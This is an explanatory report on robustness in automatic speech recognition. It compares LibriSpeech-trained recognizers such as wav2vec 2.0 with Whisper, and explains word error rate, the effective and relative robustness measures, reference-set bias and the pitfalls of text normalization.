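# Diverse training data and in-domain fine-tuning as sources of robustness in speech recognition

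## How speech recognizers are trained and tested

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text. Speech recognizers, the programs that do this, are used in dictation software, voice assistants, video captioning and meeting transcription. Modern recognizers are neural networks that learn from examples of speech, and their accuracy depends heavily on where those examples come from. A recognizer trained on audiobooks can transcribe other audiobooks almost without error but still garble phone calls.

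Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared speech recognizers with a human listener in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Recognizers trained on LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings, matched or beat the listener on LibriSpeech audio but made roughly twice as many errors as the listener on other recordings. Whisper, which the same researchers built at OpenAI from varied web audio, had a similar LibriSpeech score but did far better on the other recordings. However, Whisper also had more hours of training audio, a different design, and no extra training on the collections used to test it, and any of these might explain its advantage.

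### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recognizer by its word error rate (WER). They compare its output with a reference transcript, the text that counts as correct, and find the smallest number of word changes that separates the two. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, give the formula as

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference.

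Suppose the reference is "she put the red kettle back on the old stove", which has ten words, and the recognizer produces "she put the red cattle back on old stove now". It has substituted "cattle" for "kettle", deleted the second "the" and inserted "now". That makes three errors in ten words, a word error rate (WER) of 30%. A lower WER is better. WER can exceed 100% because a recognizer can insert any number of extra words. One of the smaller Whisper models scored 225.8% on Mongolian.

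WER also counts as errors differences that no reader would call mistakes, such as "$10,000" where the reference has "ten thousand dollars". This is a particular handicap in zero-shot testing, where the recognizer has not trained on the test dataset's own training portion and so has had no chance to learn its spelling and punctuation habits from it. Radford and colleagues therefore standardize both texts before scoring by deleting fillers such as "um", expanding contractions, writing numbers as digits and converting British spellings to American ones. On several datasets this cut WER by up to half. They wrote the rules by looking for places where plain WER was unfair to Whisper, and they warn that the rules may suit Whisper's style of transcription better than other recognizers'.

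*ESB* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022) takes the opposite approach for its collection of English tests, leaving in capitals and punctuation, so a missing comma counts as much as a missing word. WERs from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same recognizer on the same audio. A WER of zero is not always reachable, because reference transcripts contain mistakes and some speech is too indistinct for anyone to transcribe with confidence.

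### LibriSpeech

LibriVox is a project whose volunteers record themselves reading out-of-copyright books. In *Librispeech* (2015), Panayotov, Chen and colleagues turned about 1,000 hours of these recordings into a corpus for training and testing recognizers. The 960 hours of training data are divided into parts of 100, 360 and 500 hours (*ASAPP-ASR*, 2020), and some experiments use only the 100-hour part. The two test sets, test-clean and test-other, each contain roughly five hours of speech, from 40 and 33 speakers respectively.

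The names test-clean and test-other are slightly misleading. *Quantizing Whisper* (Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal, 2025) describes how the corpus's makers ran an older recognizer, trained on people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles, over the recordings and ranked the speakers by its WER. They chose the test-clean speakers at random from the half with lower WER and took the test-other speakers from the third quartile of WER. "Clean" therefore means that the older recognizer made relatively few errors on the speaker. *LibriTTS* (2019) reports that some of the "clean" audio has significant background noise.

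LibriSpeech became the standard test largely because it was convenient. It had 960 hours of training speech, while the *Wall Street Journal* corpus had about 80 hours. It was also free to download, while Switchboard, the usual source of telephone speech, requires a license. LibriSpeech had permissive terms of use, fixed training and test portions, and scripts for training a recognizer with Kaldi, a popular open-source toolkit. Once many groups had trained on it and reported scores on its two test sets, new groups had good reason to do the same.

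Error rates then fell further than people expected. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reported a recognizer with a WER of 5.33% on test-clean, compared with 5.83% for human transcribers. On test-other, the humans were still slightly ahead, with 12.69% to the recognizer's 13.25%. The paper suggested that a generic system had little room left to improve on clean read speech, but within seven years the best test-clean WER was 1.4%.

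Radford and colleagues argue that such comparisons with people measure two different abilities. The recognizer has usually trained on hundreds of hours of the same kind of recording, so its test audio is in-distribution. The human transcriber has had no such training, so the same audio is out-of-distribution for them. A recognizer can therefore outperform people on the test and still cope badly with a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the recordings it trained on and those it later transcribes. LibriSpeech results reveal little about this weakness. Gandhi and colleagues point out that its recording conditions are good, its speakers are reading, and many of its books use antiquated language.

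### Three ways to build a recognizer

The oldest of the three routes is supervised training on one corpus. Developers run the network on transcribed recordings and adjust its parameters to make its output match the transcripts more closely. They often distort the audio too. A common technique, SpecAugment, blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency, so that the network has to use whatever remains. This adds some artificial variety, but a recognizer trained this way on LibriSpeech still learns only from recordings of people reading books aloud.

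Transcribed speech is scarce, so self-supervised pre-training starts with audio alone. The best-known example is *wav2vec 2.0* (2020). Its first layers turn the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, each representing a short slice of audio. The training program hides some of these vectors, and the rest of the network must pick out a simplified, coded version of each hidden one from a set of decoys. To do this well, it has to learn regularities of speech, such as which sounds tend to follow which. Developers then add a small output layer and fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train the whole network on transcribed speech.

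The largest wav2vec 2.0 setup used about 53,000 hours of unlabeled audio for pre-training, then between ten minutes and 960 hours of labeled speech for fine-tuning. With all 960 hours, its word error rate was 1.8% on test-clean and 3.3% on test-other. The unlabeled audio also came from audiobooks, so pre-training, fine-tuning and testing all used much the same kind of recording.

This route requires fine-tuning because pre-training produces a network that can represent speech but can't transcribe it. Radford and colleagues warn that a network being fine-tuned will learn any pattern that raises its score on the dataset at hand, including patterns that hold nowhere else. Their evidence comes from image recognition, so it doesn't settle whether the same happens with speech. Fine-tuning one model on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, raised its accuracy there by 9.2% but didn't improve its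 average accuracy on seven other collections of images showing the same objects.

The third route is weak supervision, which means training on transcripts found with the audio, such as web captions, that nobody has checked line by line. Whisper is the main example. Its developers collected 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying text from the internet. About 117,000 of those hours are transcribed speech in other languages, 125,000 pair non-English speech with English translations, and the remaining 438,000 or so are English transcription. Speech recognizers produced many of the captions online, so the developers wrote filters to detect signs of machine output, such as text all in capitals or without commas. They also trained an early model, checked the sources where it had the highest error rates, and removed those with captions that were partial or out of sync with the audio.

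Whisper then learned to predict the text of 30-second audio segments, so it can transcribe as soon as training ends. The researchers fine-tuned it briefly on transcripts without speaker labels, because it tended to guess speakers' names. They tested it zero-shot, without in-domain fine-tuning, which is further training on labeled recordings from the domain of the test.

### The other test sets

To see how a recognizer does away from LibriSpeech, researchers run it on other collections. These nine recur:

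- TED-LIUM consists of talks from TED conferences; *TED-LIUM 3* (2018) describes the current release, with about 450 hours.
- Common Voice, a Mozilla project that Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, introduced, has volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers vote on the recordings.
- Switchboard has about 2,400 telephone conversations on set topics among 543 Americans, whom an automated operator paired up, according to Godfrey and Holliman (1993), in *Switchboard-1 Release 2*.
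- CallHome is also telephone speech but less formal: Canavan, Graff and colleagues (2026), in *CALLHOME American English Second Edition*, re-released 120 unscripted calls, mostly to family or close friends.
- AMI contains about 100 hours of meetings, with separate versions from headset microphones and from a microphone farther away.
- CHiME-6 comes from twenty dinner parties in real homes, each with four friends who cook, eat and talk for at least two hours, as *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020) explains.
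- CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, consists of interviews, and ORAAL (2023), the resource site behind it, puts the number of speakers at over 220.
- VoxPopuli draws on European Parliament recordings from 2009 to 2020, according to *VoxPopuli* (2021); many of the people speaking English in it are not native speakers.
- Fleurs, from Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *FLEURS*, has people read the same sentences in 102 languages, with about 12 hours of speech in each.

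The test for the two telephone sets is usually Hub5 2000, a small, separate collection with parts named Switchboard and CallHome. A "Switchboard score" is therefore computed on a few hours of speech rather than on the whole corpus.

These sets depart from LibriSpeech in different ways. Common Voice and Fleurs are read speech, like LibriSpeech, so a poor score on them is more likely to come from accents, microphones or vocabulary than from conversational style. A poor score on CHiME-6 could have many causes, since its speakers move about and talk over one another.

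### What could explain the difference

A recognizer tuned on LibriSpeech can differ from Whisper in at least five ways. The first is data size, the number of hours of training audio. The second is data breadth, the variety of speakers, accents, settings, microphones and speaking styles in that audio. The third is match, how closely the training audio resembles the recordings in a particular test. The other two are in-domain fine-tuning and model design.

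Size, breadth and match are easy to confuse, because a huge web collection tends to be varied and to contain something close to most tests. An invented example separates them. Suppose a team trains the same model, from scratch, on each of these corpora:

| Corpus | Hours | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | Audiobooks |
| B | 10,000 | Audiobooks |
| C | 1,000 | 250 each of audiobooks, phone calls, meetings and lectures |
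| D | 1,000 | Phone calls |

Comparing A with B tests the effect of size. Comparing A with C tests the effect of breadth at equal hours, but only if the team chooses a suitable test set. C includes 250 hours of phone calls and A includes none, so C might do better on phone calls only because its training data matches the test. D is as narrow as A, yet it could well beat C on phone calls. To test whether breadth helps with unfamiliar speech, the team would need recordings of a kind that none of the corpora contains, such as courtroom hearings. Even then, a skeptic could argue that hearings sound a bit like meetings, and that breadth helps only by making a partial match more likely.

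*Libriheavy* (2023) describes a real corpus close to corpus B, with 50,794 hours of labeled speech from 6,736 speakers, all of it from LibriVox audiobooks. Its small subset has 509 hours and 417 speakers. The full corpus has about 100 times as many hours and 16 times as many speakers, so even within audiobooks, more hours bring more voices. A corpus can also be broad in one way and narrow in another. *SPGISpeech* (2021) presents 5,000 hours of company earnings calls with about 50,000 speakers. That is a tenth of Libriheavy's audio with more than seven times as many speakers, but nearly all of it is business talk.

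A larger training set can give better results than one that matches the test data more closely. In an early example, Panayotov and colleagues found that models trained on LibriSpeech made fewer errors on the *Wall Street Journal* tests than models trained on the *Wall Street Journal* corpus itself. One explanation, from online notes on their paper, *LIBRISPEECH*, is that the larger amount of training data (1,000 hours against 82) outweighed the mismatch in the audio. That is plausible, but LibriSpeech also has far more speakers, so its greater variety may have helped too.

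Fine-tuning is related to how closely the training data match the test data, but the two are different. A developer can mix 1,000 hours of audiobooks into a varied training set from the start, or train on the varied audio first and the audiobooks last. The recordings are the same in both cases, but in the second, the final updates to the network are all based on audiobooks and may overwrite some of what it had learned about other speech.

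Model design covers the number of parameters, the layout of the network and the task it trains on. Radford and colleagues chose an existing layout for Whisper so that they would not confuse the effects of data with those of an improved model. Whisper still differs from wav2vec 2.0 in a way that could affect robustness. It writes each piece of its transcript based partly on the text so far, so it can use context to interpret an unclear sound. The output layer on wav2vec 2.0 predicts letters for each slice of audio separately, and it gets comparable help only if developers attach a language model, a second program that scores how likely a sequence of words is.

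## Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

A recognizer that makes fewer errors than another on phone calls may be more accurate on speech in general. To find out whether a change in training helps specifically with unfamiliar recordings, researchers need a measure of robustness that accounts for general accuracy. Speech researchers adopted such a measure from image classification.

### Effective and relative robustness

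Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on the standard ImageNet test set and on "shifted" sets of photos that other researchers had collected in different ways. They explain the problem with two imaginary classifiers. The first scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on a shifted set, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

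Their measure compares each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. They took 78 classifiers whose developers had used no special robustness technique, plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, and fitted a curve, β. Given a model's accuracy on the standard or reference set, β predicts its accuracy on the shifted set. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

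ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ref(f))

A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. The curve is a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be useless, because a technique might lower both accuracies and lower the reference accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. It compares a model f with f′, the same model after some intervention, such as a change to its training:

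τ(f′) = acc_shift(f′) − acc_shift(f)

Taori and colleagues found a case where the two measures had opposite signs. Adversarial training teaches a classifier with images altered slightly to fool it. On a test that requires correct answers across neighboring video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so users would have been better off with the ordinary versions. They recommend an intervention only if both numbers are positive.

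### Restating the measures for word error rate

For speech, lower scores are better, so both subtractions have to be reversed to keep positive numbers meaning "more robust":

ρ(f) = β(WER_ref(f)) − WER_shift(f)

τ(f′) = WER_shift(f) − WER_shift(f′)

Here β predicts the shifted WER from the reference WER. The logit scale doesn't carry over completely to WER, because the logit is undefined for values above 100%.

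In this example with invented numbers, ordinary recognizers trained on audiobooks follow the line β(x) = 10 + 5x, where x is the WER on LibriSpeech and β(x) is the expected WER on phone calls, both in percent. A recognizer with a LibriSpeech WER of 3% should then have a WER of 25% on phone calls. Its developers try three changes, each applied separately to the original recognizer.

| Version | LibriSpeech WER | Phone-call WER | Predicted phone-call WER | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
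| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3% | 25% | 25% | 0 | – |
| A | 2% | 20% | 20% | 0 | +5 |
| B | 6% | 32% | 40% | +8 | −7 |
| C | 4% | 18% | 30% | +12 | +7 |

Version A is better on phone calls, but only by as much as its better LibriSpeech score predicts. Version B is worse than the original on both tests, and it beats its prediction by 8 points because its LibriSpeech score has become so bad. Version C loses a little accuracy on audiobooks and gains a lot on phone calls, as one would hope from varied training data.

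Other studies calculate robustness differently. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a recognizer's WER on clean speech from its WER on difficult speech. By that measure, version A is more robust than the original because its gap is 18 points instead of 22. But the gap also depends on how hard the recordings are for anyone to transcribe. Taori and colleagues could treat a perfect classifier's gap as roughly zero because people had checked the labels in the test sets, whereas any transcriber would likely make more errors on a noisy dinner party than on an audiobook.

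*Whisper-LM* (2025), a study of Whisper models fine-tuned for languages such as Basque and Galician, does not use the fitted curve and instead assumes that a change to a recognizer should cut errors by the same percentage on unfamiliar recordings as on familiar ones. Any shortfall on the unfamiliar recordings counts against the change. Version A cuts errors by 33% on LibriSpeech and by 20% on phone calls, so it scores −13 points. Version A is therefore more robust than the original recognizer by one definition, less robust by another, and unchanged by a third.

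Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) use the term "relative robustness" more loosely in *OLMoASR*, to compare their web-trained recognizers with separately built LibriSpeech ones rather than a single model before and after a change. A difference in robustness could then come from anything that differs between the two groups.

### Why there is a curve to fit

Effective robustness makes sense only if a model's accuracy on the reference data predicts its accuracy on the shifted data. Older theory gave little reason to expect this, because it only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, and models could fall anywhere within that limit.

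Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found a much more regular relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets. For each pair of test sets, they rescaled the accuracies much as Taori and colleagues had, fitted a straight line, and measured R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 between ImageNet and a newer test set built the same way, and 0.984 between satellite photos from different periods and regions. Old methods such as nearest neighbors fell on the same lines as modern neural networks.

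Changing a model's size, settings or training time moved it along the line but not off it, and so did training on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. Taori and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet, where cutting the training set by factors of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. If speech behaves like this, more hours of the same audiobooks should improve a recognizer on phone calls only as much as they improve it on LibriSpeech, and a recognizer above the line must owe its extra robustness to something else.

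Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why the line appears. Each example is a list of d numbers. Examples of the two classes form round clouds centered at μ and −μ, with spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ separates them. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift then rescales the centers by α and the spread by γ, and moves the centers a distance c in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

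Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ref) + (c/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a linear function of the reference accuracy. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with Δ. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and every classifier falls near the same line.

The argument holds only if θ and Δ are unrelated. Extra training data can break that condition if it contains information about the shift, and the model may then lie above the line. Transcription is far more complicated than sorting points into two clouds, but a varied speech corpus that includes some phone calls could similarly provide information about a shift to telephone speech.

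Models don't always follow the line. On tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, stayed on the CIFAR-10 line, while ImageNet classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning did not. On wildlife photos, however, pre-trained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, even after fine-tuning. These results make it plausible that fine-tuning can remove effective robustness, but they don't show that it always does.

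Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, tested whether accuracy on noisy audio rises linearly with accuracy on clean audio. They trained 40 models of five types, with 20,000 to 37 million parameters each, to identify one-second spoken commands. They repeated the training under several conditions, producing more than 300 models in all. When the training audio was clean, accuracy on clean commands predicted accuracy on noisy ones with an R² of 0.71, though the relation was not linear among the weakest models. When they mixed vehicle noise, gunshots and similar sounds into the training audio, R² rose above 0.87.

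*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can destroy the correlation or even make it negative. Background noise in the recordings had no such effect here. The correlation was weaker, though, for commands from other speech collections. It almost disappeared when the models took their input from HuBERT, a self-supervised speech model, because nearly all the models then scored so high that their scores varied little.

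This supports the idea of a baseline curve for speech, but picking one of 35 commands is much easier than transcribing a conversation. For full transcription, the curve is based on few models. Ngo and colleagues used 11 recognizers. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with 14. Five of those were versions of wav2vec 2.0, and two were trained on a mixture of datasets. With so few models, an effective robustness of a point or two would mean little.

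### The choice of reference set

Radford and colleagues chose LibriSpeech as their reference because it is central to the field and many released models were trained on it. It is in-distribution for those models but less so for Whisper, which they tested zero-shot. This difference alone can produce effective robustness.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem by comparing image classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. Each group seemed more robust when the reference test set came from the other group's data source. Models scored lower on the unfamiliar reference set, which lowered their predicted accuracy under distribution shift and made that prediction easier to beat.

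Their correction uses one reference set for each kind of training data. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the prediction becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where expit reverses the logit and w₁, w₂ and b come from the fit. Geometrically, this replaces the line with a plane. To fit it, Shi and colleagues used models trained on each collection alone and on mixtures of the two.

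Most of the apparent robustness disappeared. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. The plane also gave much better predictions. In the LAION comparison, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The plane was fitted to the models being tested, which could explain the good fit, but the correction also worked on downloaded models not used to fit it. For one group of these, trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30.

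A LAION model that recognizes sketches well is just as accurate after the correction, but its score is now close to what its performance on the two reference sets would predict. The original advantage may be all that matters to someone choosing a model, but the correction removes much of the evidence that broad data teaches a general skill at handling unfamiliar inputs.

Whisper's effective robustness could be inflated in the same way. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the correction, because it requires a test set drawn from Whisper's training data, which OpenAI has not released. Even with that test set, the correction might not work well, because Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets. Web audio may well contain meetings, lectures and interviews, in which case some of the shifted speech tests would be closer to Whisper's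 training data than LibriSpeech is.

### Text normalization

Whether a recognizer does better than predicted also depends on how the texts are standardized before scoring. If standardization removes more of the errors caused by a model's transcription style on the shifted sets than on LibriSpeech, it increases the model's measured effective robustness.

Radford and colleagues compared their normalizer with one from FairSpeech, a separate project on racial disparities in speech recognition, to see whether theirs favors Whisper. On most datasets, the choice of normalizer did not affect Whisper significantly more than the other recognizers. But on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, CallHome and Switchboard, Whisper's own normalizer lowered Whisper's WER by significantly more than it lowered theirs. The difference came from how the normalizers treat contractions in the two telephone sets and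 numbers, including sums of money, in the *Wall Street Journal* set.

This is arguably fair, since a normalizer is meant to remove differences of this kind. wav2vec 2.0 has to spell numbers out, so its output needs less normalization when the reference spells them out too. Still, Whisper's lead on those three sets comes partly from the scoring rules. On the remaining sets, the check gives no sign that the choice of normalizer favors Whisper.

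Even careful normalization rules can count a correct transcript as wrong. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that Whisper's normalizer, which many benchmarks now use, gives a WER of 400% when the reference is "One hundred, two, one, one." and the transcript is "100, 2, 1, 1." The normalizer joins the numbers in the reference into the single word "10211" but turns the transcript into four words, which results in one substitution and three insertions against a one-word reference.

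Such cases are rare enough that the average effect is modest, but it can change a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran one Whisper model on English VoxPopuli twice, once without a prompt and once with a prompt that encouraged it to write numbers as words. The prompted run had a slightly lower WER against references with spelled-out numbers (8.38% versus 8.46%), but a higher WER after they standardized the numbers in both texts (8.36% versus 7.87%). In Polish parliamentary speeches, which are full of dates and sums of money, the treatment of numbers could shift WER by more than two percentage points. A shift of that size matters a great deal when two recognizers have similar error rates, but much less when one makes twice as many errors as the other.

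Most of the reduction in WER from text normalization comes from simple steps. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports that lowercasing the text and removing punctuation reduced average WER from 21.83% to 11.29%. Adding Whisper's other rules, with some extensions for German, reduced it only to 10.16%. Normalization is riskier outside English. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) reports that Whisper's routine for other languages deletes vowel signs from Hindi, Bengali and Tamil as if they were punctuation, so a recognizer can get a vowel wrong without raising its WER.

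### Overall robustness

High effective robustness can come from a poor reference score, as with version B in the table. Whisper's smallest model, a milder case, has a WER of 6.7% on test-clean, far worse than the best LibriSpeech-trained recognizer, but the two perform roughly equally on other recordings. The small model therefore has high effective robustness, but choosing it over the other recognizer would bring little benefit for transcribing phone calls.

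Baranger and Maison scored a model's robustness by how much the gap between its two test accuracies had narrowed. After training with environmental noise, the models' average robustness score on Common Voice commands was 30.41, by far the highest in the study. Yet the sum of their accuracies on the clean and Common Voice tests had fallen by an average of six percentage points. The score is an average of ratios, so a few models with almost no gap left could account for most of it.

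For this reason, Radford and colleagues also measure overall robustness, the average error across many test sets. This measure needs no baseline curve or reference set, so it avoids the problem that Shi and colleagues found. But it can't distinguish a recognizer that copes well with unfamiliar speech from one that is good at everything, so the two measures should be used together.

The average WER gives more weight to difficult recordings. Cutting a recognizer's WER from 60% to 50% on dinner parties lowers the average more than cutting it from 6% to 3% on lectures, even though the first change removes only a sixth of the errors and the second removes half. Averaging the relative reductions instead would give the lectures more weight. Either way, the result depends on which test sets the researchers include, and a collection with several sets of telephone speech will favor recognizers trained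 on phone calls.

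## Comparing released models: LibriSpeech-tuned recognizers and Whisper

By 2022, the best recognizer made about a quarter as many errors as people on LibriSpeech's test-clean set. On other recordings, however, recognizers trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as people. Whisper closed most of that gap with people, but it differed from the older recognizers in many ways at once.

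### People and machines on the same test

Radford and colleagues attribute the reversal to the recognizers' training on audiobooks. If they are right, a recognizer should lose its advantage on recordings that don't resemble its training data. A recognizer with broad training and no tuning should also have roughly the same error rate as people.

*Deep Speech 2* reports an early test of the first prediction. The recognizer's training speech included LibriSpeech and other read English. In one test, the same speakers read newspaper sentences in a quiet place and in buses, cafés and streets. The recognizer's WER was 3.34% in quiet and 21.79% in real noise, while people's was 3.46% and 11.84%. People also made fewer errors on most accents. For example, on readers from Britain, Ireland, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand, people had a WER of 8.15% and the recognizer had 13.56%. On Indian accents,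 both had a WER of about 22%.

A lack of in-domain training can't fully explain why recognizers do worse than people. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) describes a recognizer built for phone conversations that still did worse than people, with a WER of 5.5% on the Switchboard part of Hub5 2000 and 10.3% on the CallHome part. Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, report WERs of 6.5% and 5.9% on two sets of broadcast news, against 3.6% and 2.8% for the best human transcribers. Better designs might have outperformed people, but specializing in a kind of speech was clearly not enough. Audiobooks may just be the first kind of speech on which recognizers matched people.

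The measured gap between people and recognizers also depends on who transcribes the speech. For *Deep Speech 2*, two paid online workers transcribed each clip of about five seconds, and the researchers kept the better transcript. The 2017 telephone study measured human performance again after Microsoft had announced human-level performance on phone calls, and found that people may be considerably better than earlier reports suggested. Radford and colleagues used one person, marked "Alec" on their plot, and based their claim about twice as many errors on that person's average over Common Voice, CHiME-6 and TED-LIUM.

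A larger listening test gives much the same ratio. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people transcribe English sentences with and without background noise. On clean recordings, a wav2vec 2.0 model got 3.9% of words wrong and the listeners 4.9%. With noise, the figures were 29.8% and 14.4%. A small English-only Whisper model did about as well as the listeners in noise, with an error rate of 14.1%, and a much larger one had 5.9%. These figures slightly understate Whisper's errors because the researchers capped the error on any file at 100%. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times, and in a wider set of recordings from the same study, one file had a word error rate above 2,000%.

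### What Whisper learned from

Whisper's developers wanted variety in the audio but not in the quality of the captions. They removed captions that looked machine-made, near-duplicate captions, and sources with high error rates. They also used a program to identify the language spoken in each recording. If it differed from the caption's language, they dropped the recording from the transcription data, but if the caption was in English, they kept the pair as an example of translation.

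The filters were imperfect. Most of the 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English translations were actually English speech with English captions, because the program had misclassified the audio as Welsh.

Whisper's developers left the captions' capitals, punctuation and number formats as they were, so the model learned to write ordinary text. To keep test material out of the web collection, they compared the collection's transcripts with those of the test sets they thought most likely to overlap. TED-LIUM 3 is the only one of these sets they name.

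### A matched pair

To separate robustness from general accuracy, Radford and colleagues looked for a LibriSpeech recognizer with nearly the same test-clean score as Whisper Large V2. The closest was a version of wav2vec 2.0 Large, run without a separate language model. It was pre-trained and fine-tuned on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audio, according to its model page, Facebook's *Wav2Vec2-Large-960h*.

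| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 Large WER (%) | Whisper Large V2 WER (%) | Reduction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 6.2 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 7.7 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Fleurs (English) | 14.6 | 4.4 | 69.9 |
| Common Voice | 29.9 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
| Artie | 24.5 | 6.2 | 74.7 |
| VoxPopuli (English) | 17.9 | 7.3 | 59.2 |
| TED-LIUM | 10.5 | 4.0 | 61.9 |
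| CORAAL | 35.6 | 16.2 | 54.5 |
| CallHome | 34.8 | 17.6 | 49.4 |
| Switchboard | 28.3 | 13.8 | 51.2 |
| AMI, headset microphones | 37.0 | 16.9 | 54.3 |
| AMI, distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 |
| CHiME-6 | 65.8 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| Average without test-clean | 29.3 | 12.8 | 55.2 |

The 55.2% in the last row is the mean of the 13 reductions above it. Calculating the reduction from the mean error rates instead gives 1 − 12.8/29.3, or about 56%. This gives more weight to hard sets such as CHiME-6, but the two results are close because Whisper's advantage is large on both easy and hard sets.

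The 13 sets overlap more than the table shows. Artie is a subset of Common Voice, AMI appears twice, and test-other consists of audiobooks, which wav2vec 2.0 had trained on. Without test-other, the mean reduction is 58.5%. The scoring rules favor Whisper on the *Wall Street Journal* set and the two telephone sets, but its advantage on them is below average, so leaving them out raises the mean to 56.8%.

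Some of the largest error reductions are on Common Voice and Fleurs, where people read sentences aloud. This means wav2vec 2.0 performed poorly on other read speech as well as on conversation. Whisper's advantage nearly disappears on test-other, the harder LibriSpeech audiobooks, as expected if its strength lies mainly in kinds of recording absent from wav2vec 2.0's training data.

### Other recognizers on the same recordings

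Radford and colleagues list scores for all the models they ran. The averages below are unweighted means over the same 13 sets. All the scores come from greedy decoding, in which the recognizer takes the most probable output at each step without comparing alternative transcripts.

| Recognizer | Training speech | test-clean WER (%) | Average WER on 13 other sets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S2T Large | LibriSpeech | 3.3 | 38.3 |
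| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | 2.7 | 29.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, mixed pre-training | Several kinds of unlabeled audio, then LibriSpeech | 2.6 | 23.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, more audiobooks | Unlabeled audiobooks, then LibriSpeech | 1.8 | 23.0 |
| NVIDIA CTC Large | Mixture of existing corpora | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| Whisper Tiny | Web audio | 7.6 | 25.4 |
| Whisper Small | Web audio | 3.4 | 14.8 |
| Whisper Large V2 | Web audio | 2.7 | 12.8 |

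The matched pair compares Whisper with a middling LibriSpeech recognizer. The best LibriSpeech recognizer in the comparison has an average error rate of 23.0%, and Whisper Large V2 makes about 44% fewer errors. OpenAI advertises "50% fewer errors" than models specialized for LibriSpeech, which is a fair round number for the group but somewhat overstates Whisper's advantage over the best of them.

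Whisper Tiny matches the best LibriSpeech recognizer on other recordings with about an eighth as many parameters (39 million), though the comparison depends a little on the decoding. Beam search, which tracks several candidate transcripts at once, lowers Tiny's average word error rate from 25.4% to 22.9%, but the LibriSpeech recognizers used only greedy decoding. An English-only version of Tiny averages 21.3% with greedy decoding, so the claim holds up without beam search.

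Of the two wav2vec 2.0 models with extra pre-training, one used 60,000 hours of unlabeled audiobooks (PyTorch's *WAV2VEC2_ASR_LARGE_LV60K_960H* documents a close relative), while the other's pre-training audio also included telephone calls and volunteers' recordings. The second model has a lower error rate than the audiobook model on CallHome (23.4% against 29.1%) and Switchboard (19.8% against 22.2%), but a higher one on each of the other 11 sets. Adding phone calls seems to have helped mainly with phone calls, which looks more like an effect of matching the test audio than of broader training data. However, the audiobook model also had a further round of training on its own transcripts, so the pre-training audio isn't the only difference between the two.

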